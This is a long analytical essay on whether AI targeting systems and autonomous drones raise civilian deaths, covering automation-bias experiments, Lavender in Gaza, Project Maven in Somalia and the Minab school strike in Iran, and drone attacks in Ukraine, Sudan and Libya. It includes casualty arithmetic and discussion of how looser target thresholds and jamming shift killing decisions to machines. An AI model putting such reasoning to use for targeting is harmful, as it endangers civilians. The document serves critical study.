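The reviewer's stake in the outcome may matter more. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of it. The four that found no bias all gave experts tasks that fitted their work, and other studies of experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias. The survey suggests that much of the effect comes from participants who have no incentive to check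 the AI's output.

This is encouraging for an army that punishes careless killing, but much less so for one that doesn't. An officer whose superiors never ask about dead civilians has about as little reason to check a target as an online worker has to check an answer after dozens of questions.

Commanders can also influence how far their staff trust the software. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested. That is sensible if the testing took place, but a commander could exaggerate the testing. Kahn and colleagues add that an army may instruct its staff, through its procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Operators without automation bias could then still approve the wrong targets because they were following those instructions.

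### From hypothetical choices to real ones

The largest effect in these experiments was the commanders' restraint after losing a drone, which counts against the idea that replacing soldiers makes it easier to choose to kill. The voters' preference for drones supports that idea only weakly, because the preference disappeared when the weather explained the choice of weapon. The operators' mistakes are more worrying, especially in reckless campaigns where commanders knowingly accept errors, because even a small rate of wrong approvals adds up over thousands of attacks.

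Lin-Greenberg cites three real cases that resemble the decisions in the wargames. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed a US Navy drone worth $130 million in 2019, the United States answered with a cyberattack, and President Trump said that a person on board would have made a "big, big difference". Three cases are too few to prove that states respond less forcefully to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, and the two incidents over Turkey differed in more than the presence of a pilot. But they suggest that the players' choices weren't just an effect of the game setting.

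Voters' hypothetical answers are a weaker guide, because leaders are fairly free to ignore them. Walsh and Schulzke note that President Bush stood by the invasion of Iraq even when the occupation was going badly. They also suggest that support from both parties may help explain why President Obama, who had promised to wind down the large troop presence in Iraq and Afghanistan, expanded drone strikes in Pakistan and elsewhere. If so, a modest effect on public opinion that couldn't win support for a large war may still sustain a small campaign for years.

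None of these experiments tested deliberate killing of civilians. The operators were trying to identify aircraft correctly, and the commanders were responding to an attack. A commander who wants to kill a town's people may benefit from automation bias in subordinates. An officer who would refuse to shoot families in a market might approve killing the same people one at a time if the software listed them as militants. An experiment could test this fairly safely by telling one group of participants that a list is wrong and leaving another group to find out. The results would be more relevant to misuse than another test of how well people recognise aircraft.

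## Evidence from AI-assisted bombing in Gaza, Somalia and Iran

Armies have already used targeting support systems in large bombing campaigns, so we can look for their effect in records of deaths. The best-documented cases are Israel's war in Gaza and American strikes in Somalia and Iran. In all three, commanders also reportedly loosened rules or skipped checks, which makes it hard to tell how many deaths would have happened without the software.

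### From surveillance to a list of targets

Targeting support systems use data that armies already collect, such as drone video, satellite images, intercepted messages and phone locations. Some software searches images for vehicles or missile launchers and marks them on a map. Other software scores people or buildings by comparing them with examples that analysts have labelled as hostile. Officers set the score that makes someone a potential target, the software lists everyone above it, and people approve or reject the names.

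After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Israel used an AI system called Lavender to score people in Gaza. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 that relied on six Israeli intelligence officers. According to a summary by Fortune (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with the people in its training data. That data included some civil defence workers, so the system could treat their habits as signs of militancy. Another system, the Gospel, proposes buildings as targets. A former intelligence officer calls it "a mass assassination factory" in The Conversation.

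Because fighters are a small share of any population, loosening the cut-off score can put many more civilians on the list. Suppose a territory has 1 million adults, of whom 40,000 are fighters. A strict cut-off catches 20,000 of the fighters and 0.1% of everyone else, which is 960 people, so about 5% of the list is wrong. A loose cut-off catches 32,000 fighters and 1% of everyone else, which is 9,600 people, so about 23% of the list is wrong. The second list is twice as long as the first but has ten times as many civilians on it. One of Abraham's sources said the size of Lavender's list kept changing because it depended on where officers set the cut-off.

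### The same error rate on ten times as many targets

Even if a longer list is no less accurate, it can lead to many more deaths. If each strike kills the person it targets, then

civilian deaths = strikes × (share of targets who are civilians + bystanders killed per strike)

The table applies this to five invented campaigns.

| Strikes | Wrong targets | Bystanders per strike | Civilians killed as targets | Bystanders killed | Total |
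|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.5 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.5 | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.5 | 50 | 500 | 550 |
| 100 | 10% | 5 | 10 | 500 | 510 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 5 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,100 |

The software's recommendations are equally accurate in the first two rows, but ten times as many civilians die in the second. An army could truthfully report that its error rate had not changed. Halving the error rate, as in the third row, saves only 50 people out of 600, because most of the dead are bystanders rather than people the software misidentified.

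Ten times as many targets produce ten times as many strikes only if the air force was short of targets. If it was short of aircraft or bombs, a longer list would mainly change which places it hit, rather than how many. The longer list might even save civilians, if the air force replaced its worst targets with better ones.

Israel seems to have been short of targets. Aviv Kochavi, who led its armed forces until January 2023, said in an interview that year that the army used to produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year, but that its AI had produced 100 in a day during the fighting of 2021, about half of which the army attacked. In a book that Abraham describes, the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit complains of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. Software like the Gospel removes the bottleneck in finding targets, but removing the one in approving them requires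 a decision about how carefully people should check.

### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender's list reportedly reached 37,000 people at its longest. Abraham's sources said that intelligence staff checked a few hundred of the names by hand and found about 90% of them correct, and that the army then gave sweeping approval to use the list. If the error rate was 10%, the list wrongly marked 3,700 people. A sample of 300 would have a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so the number could have been roughly 2,500 to 5,000, or higher if officers later lowered the threshold for marking someone.

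The approval didn't require officers to examine why the software had picked someone. An extract in Longreads (2024) quotes one source saying that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that it was male. At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Spending an hour on each name would have taken 18 people a year. An army at war could find 18 people, but it would have needed many more to finish sooner.

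Checking the target's sex also catches only some kinds of mistake. The officer might notice if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but if he had given it to his brother, the officer would hear a man's voice and approve the strike. Participants in the automation bias experiments had to check more carefully than the officer did.

The army's limits on bystander deaths probably mattered more than Lavender's mistakes. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army let officers kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant Lavender marked. When the target was a senior commander, it sometimes allowed more than 100. An error rate of 10% adds one civilian death for every ten targets, while a limit of 15 allows up to 150.

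These were limits, not averages. Killing 15 civilians for each of 37,000 people would have meant 555,000 deaths, about ten times the total that Gaza's health ministry had recorded by May 2025. Presumably, many people on the list escaped attack and many strikes killed fewer civilians than the rules allowed. Still, the army often attacked people at home, where their families were. A third system, called Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when someone on the list returned home.

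Israel disputes much of this. Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the Israeli military did not deny that Lavender exists, but described it as a database for comparing intelligence sources. The military says it doesn't use AI to identify militants, and that analysts independently examine whether each target meets the requirements of the law of war. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), its position is that the software only advises and humans make the key decisions. The officers are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their account.

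A person could have approved every strike, as Israel says, after looking at it for 20 seconds, as the officers say. The two sides disagree about how much that person did, and only the army's logs could settle it. If the officers are right, this was close to the case of the commander with the loose match, because the army had measured the error rate before it gave up most of the checks. The wrongful deaths would then be hard to call accidents. Whether the bystander deaths were excessive is a separate question. The law sets no number, but it is hard to see how killing one junior fighter could routinely justify killing 15 civilians.

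### How many of Gaza's dead were civilians

In August 2025 the *Guardian* and +972 reported on a classified Israeli database that named about 8,900 fighters whom the army considered dead or probably dead as of that May. By then Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. If all the others were civilians, civilians made up 83% of the dead.

Israel's military said the figures were incorrect, and it had earlier claimed to have killed about 20,000 fighters. By that count, civilians would be 62% of the same total, or about 33,000 people. The 83% figure could be too high because the database may have left out fighters whom nobody identified by name. The 20,000 may have included people whom soldiers assumed to be fighters because of where they died, so 62% could be too low. The ministry's total leaves out many bodies under the rubble.

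Either share is far higher than a 10% error rate alone could produce. If every death had come from a strike on a target marked by Lavender, and 10% of those targets were wrong, each strike would have had to kill about 1.4 bystanders for civilians to make up 62% of the dead, and about 4.3 for them to make up 83%. But many people died in ground fighting, in attacks on buildings and in strikes unrelated to Lavender, and nobody has published how many deaths resulted from its list. The disputed civilian share therefore matters for judging the war, but it is a poor measure of how well the software worked.

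### Project Maven in Somalia

Project Maven is the Pentagon's main AI targeting programme. It trains software to recognise objects in drone video and satellite images, and combines the results with other intelligence for the officers who plan strikes. Palantir, an American software company, took over from Google as a main contractor in 2018. According to *Maven's dawn* (2026), the programme reached the Somali air base of Baledogle, where American special forces were fighting the Islamist group al-Shabaab, in December 2017.

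Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, published that analysis jointly with the Intercept on 18 November 2026. It compares the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. The counts here come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
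|---|---|---|
| Recorded US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths per strike rose by about a third, but the number of strikes more than doubled. If strikes had stayed as deadly as before, 153 of them would have killed about 60 civilians. So 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes, and the other 19 came from strikes killing more civilians on average.

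Even that second part may be partly due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the true risk of harming civilians had been the same in both periods, a gap at least that large would still appear about a quarter of the time. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) sets out to test the claim that Maven made strikes safer. The figures don't support that claim, but they also don't establish that Maven made each strike more dangerous.

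The main obstacle to blaming Maven is that the rules for strikes also changed. In March 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which let commanders apply a lower standard than the previous requirement of near certainty that no civilians would die. Looser rules would be expected to produce more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike, and both increased. The first period also includes about nine months under the new rules, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate strict rules from loose ones. Maven's integration lead, Colin Carroll, described Somalia at the time as "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars.

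What happened after 2019 suggests that presidents have more influence than software on how often the United States bombs Somalia. Common Dreams gives 63 American strikes for 2019 alone, then 51 in the whole four years of President Biden's term, about 13 a year. The Pentagon still had Maven throughout that term. In Trump's second term the number rose to 96 by November 2025, and DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports a new record for 2026. (These are counts of strikes that the military announced, so they don't match Airwars' counts.)

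A better comparison would separate the strikes that used Maven from those that didn't, but the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used it. The Pentagon's casualty figures are little help. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command, which runs the strikes, maintained that more than a decade of attacks had killed or injured only two civilians. But its internal documents had tracked allegations of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019. Last year it stopped publishing casualty estimates.

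### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. American planners were already using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for viewing intelligence and planning strikes on one screen. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds.

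The American strikes that morning hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during the school week. Iranian officials counted 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026). *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Other Iranian figures exceed 175. US senators wrote in a letter that such a toll would make this the US military's deadliest incident for civilians since 1991, when it bombed a shelter in Iraq and killed more than 400, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

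The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the base. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites satellite images showing that a wall went up between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016.

According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission investigated the attack using interviews with 73 people, satellite images, video and analysis of the munitions. It found that two munitions hit the school a short time apart, and that the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved after the first. It concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile meant for the base. This doesn't mean that anyone in the American chain of command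 knew it was a school.

The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a strike that killed 22 civilians in Lamerd the same day. That is a lower standard than a criminal court requires for a conviction. The report isn't legally binding, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, and the White House and the State Department rejected it. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, the legal scholar Gabor Rona (2026) writes that the mission attributed the Minab strike to a reckless failure to verify the target, but he thinks it could have argued the case more convincingly.

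### What went wrong before the strike

The Pentagon opened its own inquiry but had not released the findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek, so the American account comes mostly from unnamed officials. The most detailed version is a CNN report of 7 July, which Yuan (2026) summarises for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Two military databases carried warnings that records on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Pentagon leaders were pressing junior officers for targets quickly, so analysts first updated the records on the most urgent targets, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority records were still out of date when the war began, and some relied on ten-year-old intelligence, but senior commanders approved the strikes anyway.

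Satellite images could have shown the mistake. CNN reported that pictures from 2016 show a fence and a separate school entrance, and that one from December 2025 shows people apparently playing in the yard.

An American analyst may have identified the site as a school in 2019. Bloomberg reported in June that the analyst did so but recorded it in a tool not connected to the official target database. That account comes from *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (2026), a second-hand summary on an internet forum, so it deserves less weight than CNN's. Bloomberg's sources said that investigators had finished the inquiry in April, whereas CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) says that it had stalled for months because leaders had not ordered a standard review of the intelligence.

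This evidence doesn't establish that Maven proposed the school as a target. Some press reports citing American officials attribute the strike partly to over-reliance on AI, along with the old intelligence and the ignored warnings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

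Palantir's reply may be correct, but software can display an old record exactly as it should and still help people act on it too fast. On the other hand, the warnings in CNN's account came from databases, and people overrode them. That is closer to what the crew of the *Vincennes* did when they rejected a correct identification than to officers trusting a machine too much.

### Accident, recklessness or misuse

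The missiles hit the building they were aimed at, so the strike on the school was not the same kind of accident as the case of the farmers' pickups. It could still have been an honest mistake if commanders had good reason to believe that the building belonged to the base. CNN's account makes that hard to accept, because the commanders' own databases contained warnings not to rely on such records.

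A general warning can make deaths predictable even if the commander doesn't know that a particular building is a school. Suppose a commander approves strikes on 300 sites with old records, and one such site in 100 has since become a civilian building. There is a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) that at least one of the 300 is civilian, though the commander doesn't know which.

Checking was probably feasible too. An extra hour of checking for each of 1,000 targets would have taken 125 analysts one eight-hour shift. Trained analysts are scarce and strikes on some moving targets could not wait, but a strike on a naval base next to a school could have waited. The United States and Israel also chose when to start the war, so they had more control over the deadline than a country under attack would have. In March, before the accounts of ignored warnings appeared, Human Rights Watch (2026) said that the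 United States apparently failed to take all feasible precautions.

On the published evidence, the school bombing is best described as reckless. It would become misuse if commanders realised that some of the old targets were probably civilian and decided to accept those deaths to move faster. The Pentagon's records may show whether they did. Nothing published so far suggests that anyone wanted to kill the children, and the United States says it never intentionally targets civilians. If Maven turns out to have had no part in choosing the school, the bombing is not evidence about AI weapons.

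### Separating the software from the policy

The clearest case of AI contributing to civilian deaths is a much smaller attack in Syria in October 2019. American special forces were raiding the hideout of the Islamic State's leader while a farm labourer named Barakat was getting a lift home from an olive press with two friends. Drawing on Katrina Manson's book about Project Maven, Shabibi writes that Maven detected their vehicle after the people watching had missed it. The ground commander called in an attack. Both friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Without Maven, the three men would probably have got home. But the software had only detected a vehicle, and the commander decided that this was enough to attack it.

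No such clear judgement is possible for the larger campaigns, partly because the effects of more strikes and looser rules multiply each other. In the table of invented campaigns, the first has 100 strikes, 0.5 bystander deaths per strike and 60 civilian deaths. Adding software that finds ten times as many targets raises the total by 540. Loosening the rules to allow five bystander deaths per strike raises it by 450. Doing both raises it by 5,040. About 80% of that increase occurs only when both changes are made, so there is no good way to say what share of it belongs to the AI.

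The officers describe Gaza in roughly this way, and their account is the strongest evidence that targeting software can raise the number of deaths. Lavender gave the army a list far longer than analysts could have compiled by hand in that time, and the permissive rules made the list deadly. With strict rules and an hour of checking per name, the same software might have saved civilians. In Somalia, the change of rules could explain the whole increase. In Iran, there is reason to suspect that a faster system encouraged haste, but no public evidence that it did so in Minab.

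Permissive policies can lead to killing on this scale without any AI. American bombers killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single night in March 1945, with no list of individual targets. Targeting software seems to add the ability to attack tens of thousands of people one by one, with a stated reason for each. That may make such a campaign easier to justify to the officers who carry it out, to courts and to allies. But the software doesn't supply the aircraft and bombs. The 53,000 deaths in Gaza by May 2025, from all causes that the ministry counted, are about half a percent of the death toll of a global catastrophe.

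Armies could produce better evidence without much difficulty by recording which strikes software had proposed. Researchers could then compare those strikes with ones that people had proposed under the same rules. Reliably detecting a difference as large as the one in Somalia, between one strike in seven and one in five, would take about 600 strikes of each kind. At the usual pace of bombing in Somalia, that many strikes would take many years, but the United States hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran.

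## Evidence from drone attacks on people in Ukraine, Sudan and Libya

In Gaza, software fairly clearly helped to choose targets, but the commanders' intent is disputed. The drone attacks that have killed civilians in Ukraine and Sudan mostly provide clearer evidence of intent and weaker evidence that software helped to choose targets. UN investigators have concluded that Russian pilots in southern Ukraine deliberately hunted civilians, but those pilots picked the victims themselves. People also piloted most of the drones in Sudan or told them where to strike. These attacks are evidence of what some armed forces want to do and how easily they can get drones, but they are not evidence that the drones acted autonomously. The evidence that drones have chosen their own targets comes from three much smaller cases, in Libya, near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia.

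### The pilots in Kherson

Ukraine retook the city of Kherson in November 2022, and the Russian army withdrew across the Dnipro river. Since July 2024, Russian pilots have sent small drones over the river to attack people on foot, in cars and buses, and in ambulances. The fullest account is *They are hunting us* (2025), by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, which works for the UN Human Rights Council. The commission interviewed 91 people, examined more than 300 videos and established where 124 of them were filmed.

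Much of the footage came from the drones' own cameras. Russian Telegram channels linked to the military units posted it, often with background music and threats, and called the pilots "hunters". The footage makes intent unusually easy to prove. The pilots could see whom they were attacking, usually in daylight, and the Commission identified no soldiers or military equipment at the scene of the incidents it investigated. In January 2025, two drones approached a 47-year-old woman who was walking her dog. She tried to hide under a bush, and they dropped explosives on either side of her. She survived with concussion and shrapnel wounds.

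The Commission concluded that Russian forces had committed the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians, and that their main purpose was to spread terror. It also found that the killings amounted to murder as a crime against humanity, which requires a widespread or systematic attack on civilians that follows a policy. The Commission inferred the policy from ten months of repeated attacks by the same methods, the staff and equipment they required, and the lack of any sign that the Russian authorities had tried to stop them. Five months later, the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine's *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity targeting civilian population through drone attacks* (2025) extended the findings to more than 300 kilometres of riverbank. It traced the attacks to units under a single command and added forcible transfer to the crimes, because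 the attacks had driven thousands of people from their homes.

Russia does not recognise the Commission. Russian officials accuse Ukraine of attacking civilians with drones in occupied areas, but the Commission could not determine whether this is true because it had no access, feared for witnesses' safety and got no answers from Russia to its questions. The Commission is a fact-finding body, not a court, but its conclusion about intent rests partly on videos that the attackers' own side published, and it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for them.

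The campaign has killed fewer people than its scale might suggest. Ukrainian prosecutors counted 146 people killed and 1,405 injured by drones in two districts between June 2024 and 10 March 2025. The provincial governor reported about 3,300 drone attacks, seven deaths and 112 injuries in one 30-day period in the summer of 2024. That is roughly one death per 470 attacks, while the earlier worked example assumed one per 20 weapons. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since some of the attacks in Kherson targeted buildings and parked cars, and some of the drones flew back and attacked again. But residents also learned to stay indoors and listen for the buzzing. The example's 20% chance that a weapon which gets through will kill someone may be much too high for people who expect drone attacks.

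The latest figures cover all of Ukraine. This table is based on *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, 2026), which gives the civilian casualties the mission verified for October 2026.

| Weapon | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles and drones | 177 | 1,108 |
| Glide bombs | 92 | 331 |
| Short-range drones | 68 | 380 |
| Everything else | 35 | 162 |
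| Total | 372 | 1,981 |

Short-range drones, the kind that pilots use in Kherson, caused 18% of the deaths. The month before, they had killed or injured 562 people, according to EconoTimes' *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September* (2026), compared with 448 in October. Older weapons can still do more harm in one attack than these drones do in weeks. On 2 November, bombs hit a school in Komyshuvakha where people were collecting aid. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026) gives the Ukrainian authorities' count of 72 dead, more than short-range drones killed in the whole of October. (The mission has so far confirmed that dozens of them were civilians.)

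These figures come mostly from the Ukrainian side of the front. Russian authorities reported at least 90 deaths in occupied territory and 59 in Russia that month, from all weapons, but the mission has no access there and could not verify the vast majority of these deaths.

In Kherson region, all weapons together killed six civilians and injured 105 in October, fewer than in previous months. The mission thinks this may be partly due to a temporary local ceasefire, during which the only civilian casualties it recorded in the region were from mines. This is what one would expect if commanders can stop these attacks when they want to.

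### Drone strikes on crowds in Sudan

Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. The UN Human Rights Office counted at least 2,230 civilian deaths there between January and October 2026, according to allAfrica's *2,230 Civilian Deaths in Sudan in 10 Months, Most From Drone Strikes* (2026). Drone strikes caused more than 1,630 of those deaths, an average of more than five a day. In the first three weeks of October, drone strikes killed nearly 15 people a day, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Drone Strikes Killed 306 in Three Weeks* (2026). Both sides hit homes, markets, hospitals, camps for displaced people, power stations and water sources.

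Two of the deadliest attacks came late in 2025. On 19 September, a drone hit a mosque in the besieged city of El Fasher during dawn prayers and killed more than 70 people, according to local rescuers. On 4 December, drones struck a kindergarten in Kalogi, in South Kordofan, and then the hospital where people were taking the injured. The World Health Organization reported 114 deaths, including 63 children. Sudanese officials blamed the RSF for both attacks.

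The strikes on Kalogi killed almost as many people in one day as drones had killed in Kherson in nine months. The pilots in Kherson mostly chased one person or one vehicle at a time, while the strikes in Sudan hit places where many people had gathered and often used larger weapons. None of these attacks required AI, and an armed group can already kill many civilians quickly by striking a crowded building with a remote-controlled drone.

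The 1,630 deaths exceed the 1,000 that define a mass killing, but that threshold applies to deliberate killing in one campaign, and two opposing sides caused these deaths. The UN office found that some attacks targeted civilians and others were indiscriminate, according to allAfrica's *UN Report Details Deadly Civilian Impact of Surge in Drone Strikes* (2026). If one side had caused two-thirds of the deaths, all intentionally, it would have passed the threshold within ten months.

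Both sides in Sudan's war rely heavily on drones from abroad, and with them the war has spread far beyond the front lines, according to the head of the UN office's Sudan team in allAfrica's *Drones The Major Cause of Sudan's Civilian Deaths in 2026, Says UN* (2026). If foreign suppliers start to sell autonomous drones, there is little reason to expect Sudan's warring sides to be the last to get them.

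### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The earliest well-known claim that a drone attacked people autonomously concerns Libya. In March 2020, forces allied with the government in Tripoli were driving back fighters loyal to Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. A year later, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the arms embargo, wrote that drones and autonomous weapons had hunted down the retreating convoys. It named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, as an example. The panel wrote that such weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, which gave them a "fire, forget and find" capability.

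That statement describes what the weapon could do. The panel had good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, but it published no evidence that the software, rather than a person, selected the target in any particular attack. It also did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. The chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, said that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. STM had earlier advertised the drone's autonomous features, so the denial doesn't settle the matter either.

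People had decided which retreating force to attack and where to send the drones. If the Kargu-2 did choose anything, it was probably which truck or fighter to hit. The case shows that a weapon advertised as autonomous had reached Libya's civil war by 2020, but it is weak evidence for anything more.

### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist about a test from around two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that ten quadcopters flew to the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. Once the drones had switched to what the developers called "Terminator mode", they had no video feed or other connection, according to craigssmith's account of the same interview in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*.

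If this account is accurate, it is a much clearer case of autonomy than Libya. People chose the area and launched the drones, but they didn't select a particular soldier, vehicle or even type of target. The test would also count as human control in the sense used here, since the drones did what their users wanted in the area those users had chosen. An instruction to "attack anything in this area" might still be unlawful, because the drones might encounter a medic, a wounded soldier or a farmer who had refused to leave.

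The evidence is thin, though, and comes from a man who sells drones. The drones had no video feed to record the attack, so the developers inferred the deaths from what piloted drones showed when they flew over afterwards. Other weapons kill soldiers on that front every day, so the drones may not have caused these deaths. Two deaths from ten drones would be four times the rate in the worked example, but this test may not be typical, because a manufacturer has little reason to publicise tests in which nothing happened.

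Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says confirmation is unlikely because Ukraine's official position is that it doesn't field weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. That position has become harder to maintain. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has since said Ukrainian forces are testing drones in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. There are no reports of deaths from those tests so far.

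### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and Meduza summarise a *New York Times* investigation that relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators.

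The physical evidence of autonomy is better here than in the other two cases. About six drones flew together, and none of them was transmitting radio signals. They had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They carried small commercial computers, costing a few hundred dollars each, which the experts believe made the targeting decisions. The experts could read what kinds of object one of them had learned to recognise and attack, because its software was unencrypted (also reported in Katola, 2026, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*).

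Ukrainians handled all of this evidence, and Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees the attack. The reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in their article. Still, several independent clues support the same conclusion. A drone that carries a camera but cannot transmit its pictures is presumably using them itself.

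Several headlines described the drone as "fully autonomous", which may still overstate its autonomy. The experts believe that an operator programmed it to fly to a specific place, such as this petrol station, and that it then picked out a target there, such as a propane tank. If the operator intended it to attack the tanks at this one petrol station, they were a specific group, and the drone might count only as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions. But if it would have attacked any similar tank along the way, it had a much larger role in choosing the target. The published accounts don't make clear which was the case.

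The three people who died were probably not the target. The legal scholar Moffett (2026) writes in *Faster, not wiser* that the drone miscalculated its flight path and exploded near them as they ran for shelter. Moffett adds that treating all fuel canisters as targets is likely to be a war crime anyway. On that account, the deaths resulted from both the machine's error and a human decision to send it to a city petrol station, where people were likely to be. If the drone had worked perfectly, it might have hit the propane and killed more people.

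As far as published accounts show, the code described fuel containers, not human beings. So this was the first documented killing of civilians by a drone of this kind, but it was not an autonomous hunt for civilians, which nobody has yet documented.

### What armies use every day

Most of the autonomy now in routine use in Ukraine is terminal guidance, which takes over for the last part of the flight after a pilot has picked the target. Meduza writes that, until now, neither side has used machine vision at scale before this stage.

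The technology is spreading fast. In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a government-backed group that promotes new military technology, held a large trial of drones that guide themselves to moving ground targets. The ministry said that such guidance was already in use on the battlefield and that the trial would help it buy the best products quickly, according to Центр журналистских расследований's *Минобороны и Brave1 испытали дроны с ИИ-донаведением* (2026), a Russian-language news report. This seems to conflict with the claim in Small Wars Journal that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack, so either the rule is narrower than that or it no longer applies.

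The main reason for the shift is jamming, which tends to break the radio link close to the target. Suppose jamming stops 60 of every 100 drones. If guidance software gets half of those to their targets, the number that arrive rises from 40 to 70. Few armies at war would turn that down, and the step seems modest because a person has still chosen the target.

But this kind of guidance works only if the pilot can see a target before the link fails. As jamming covers more ground, the link fails earlier, and the drone may have no target unless it can choose one itself. Better jamming therefore tends to move the last human decision from the final seconds of the flight back to launch. This can happen without any government deciding in favour of autonomous weapons, simply because engineers keep trying to make drones work when the link is jammed.

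Armies also have reasons not to let drones choose their own targets. They have other ways to keep a pilot connected, and a drone that attacks whatever it finds may kill soldiers on its own side. That risk is serious on a front line where the two armies are close together and their positions change daily. It largely disappears when everyone in the area is on the enemy's side, as in a city behind the front. This fits Choussat's argument that autonomous weapons could be good enough for massacres before they are good enough for battle.

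### If the attackers in Kherson needed no pilots

In Kherson, the two armies are on opposite banks of the Dnipro, so a drone that attacked anyone it found on the Ukrainian side would put few Russian soldiers at risk. The attackers had already published something close to instructions for such a drone. Their Telegram channels posted a map with about 45 square kilometres marked as a "red zone" and announced that any vehicle inside it was a legitimate target.

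Replacing the pilots would probably increase deaths less than one might expect. The 3,300 attacks in 30 days come to 110 a day. The Commission identified the units involved and some of their commanders but did not say how many pilots there were, so the table uses two assumptions about how many attacks one pilot can carry out in a day. The last column applies the 2024 rate of seven deaths per 3,300 attacks.

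| Attacks per day | Pilots needed at 10 attacks a day each | Pilots needed at 3 attacks a day each | Deaths in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 11 | 37 | 7 |
| 1,100 | 110 | 367 | 70 |
| 11,000 | 1,100 | 3,667 | 700 |

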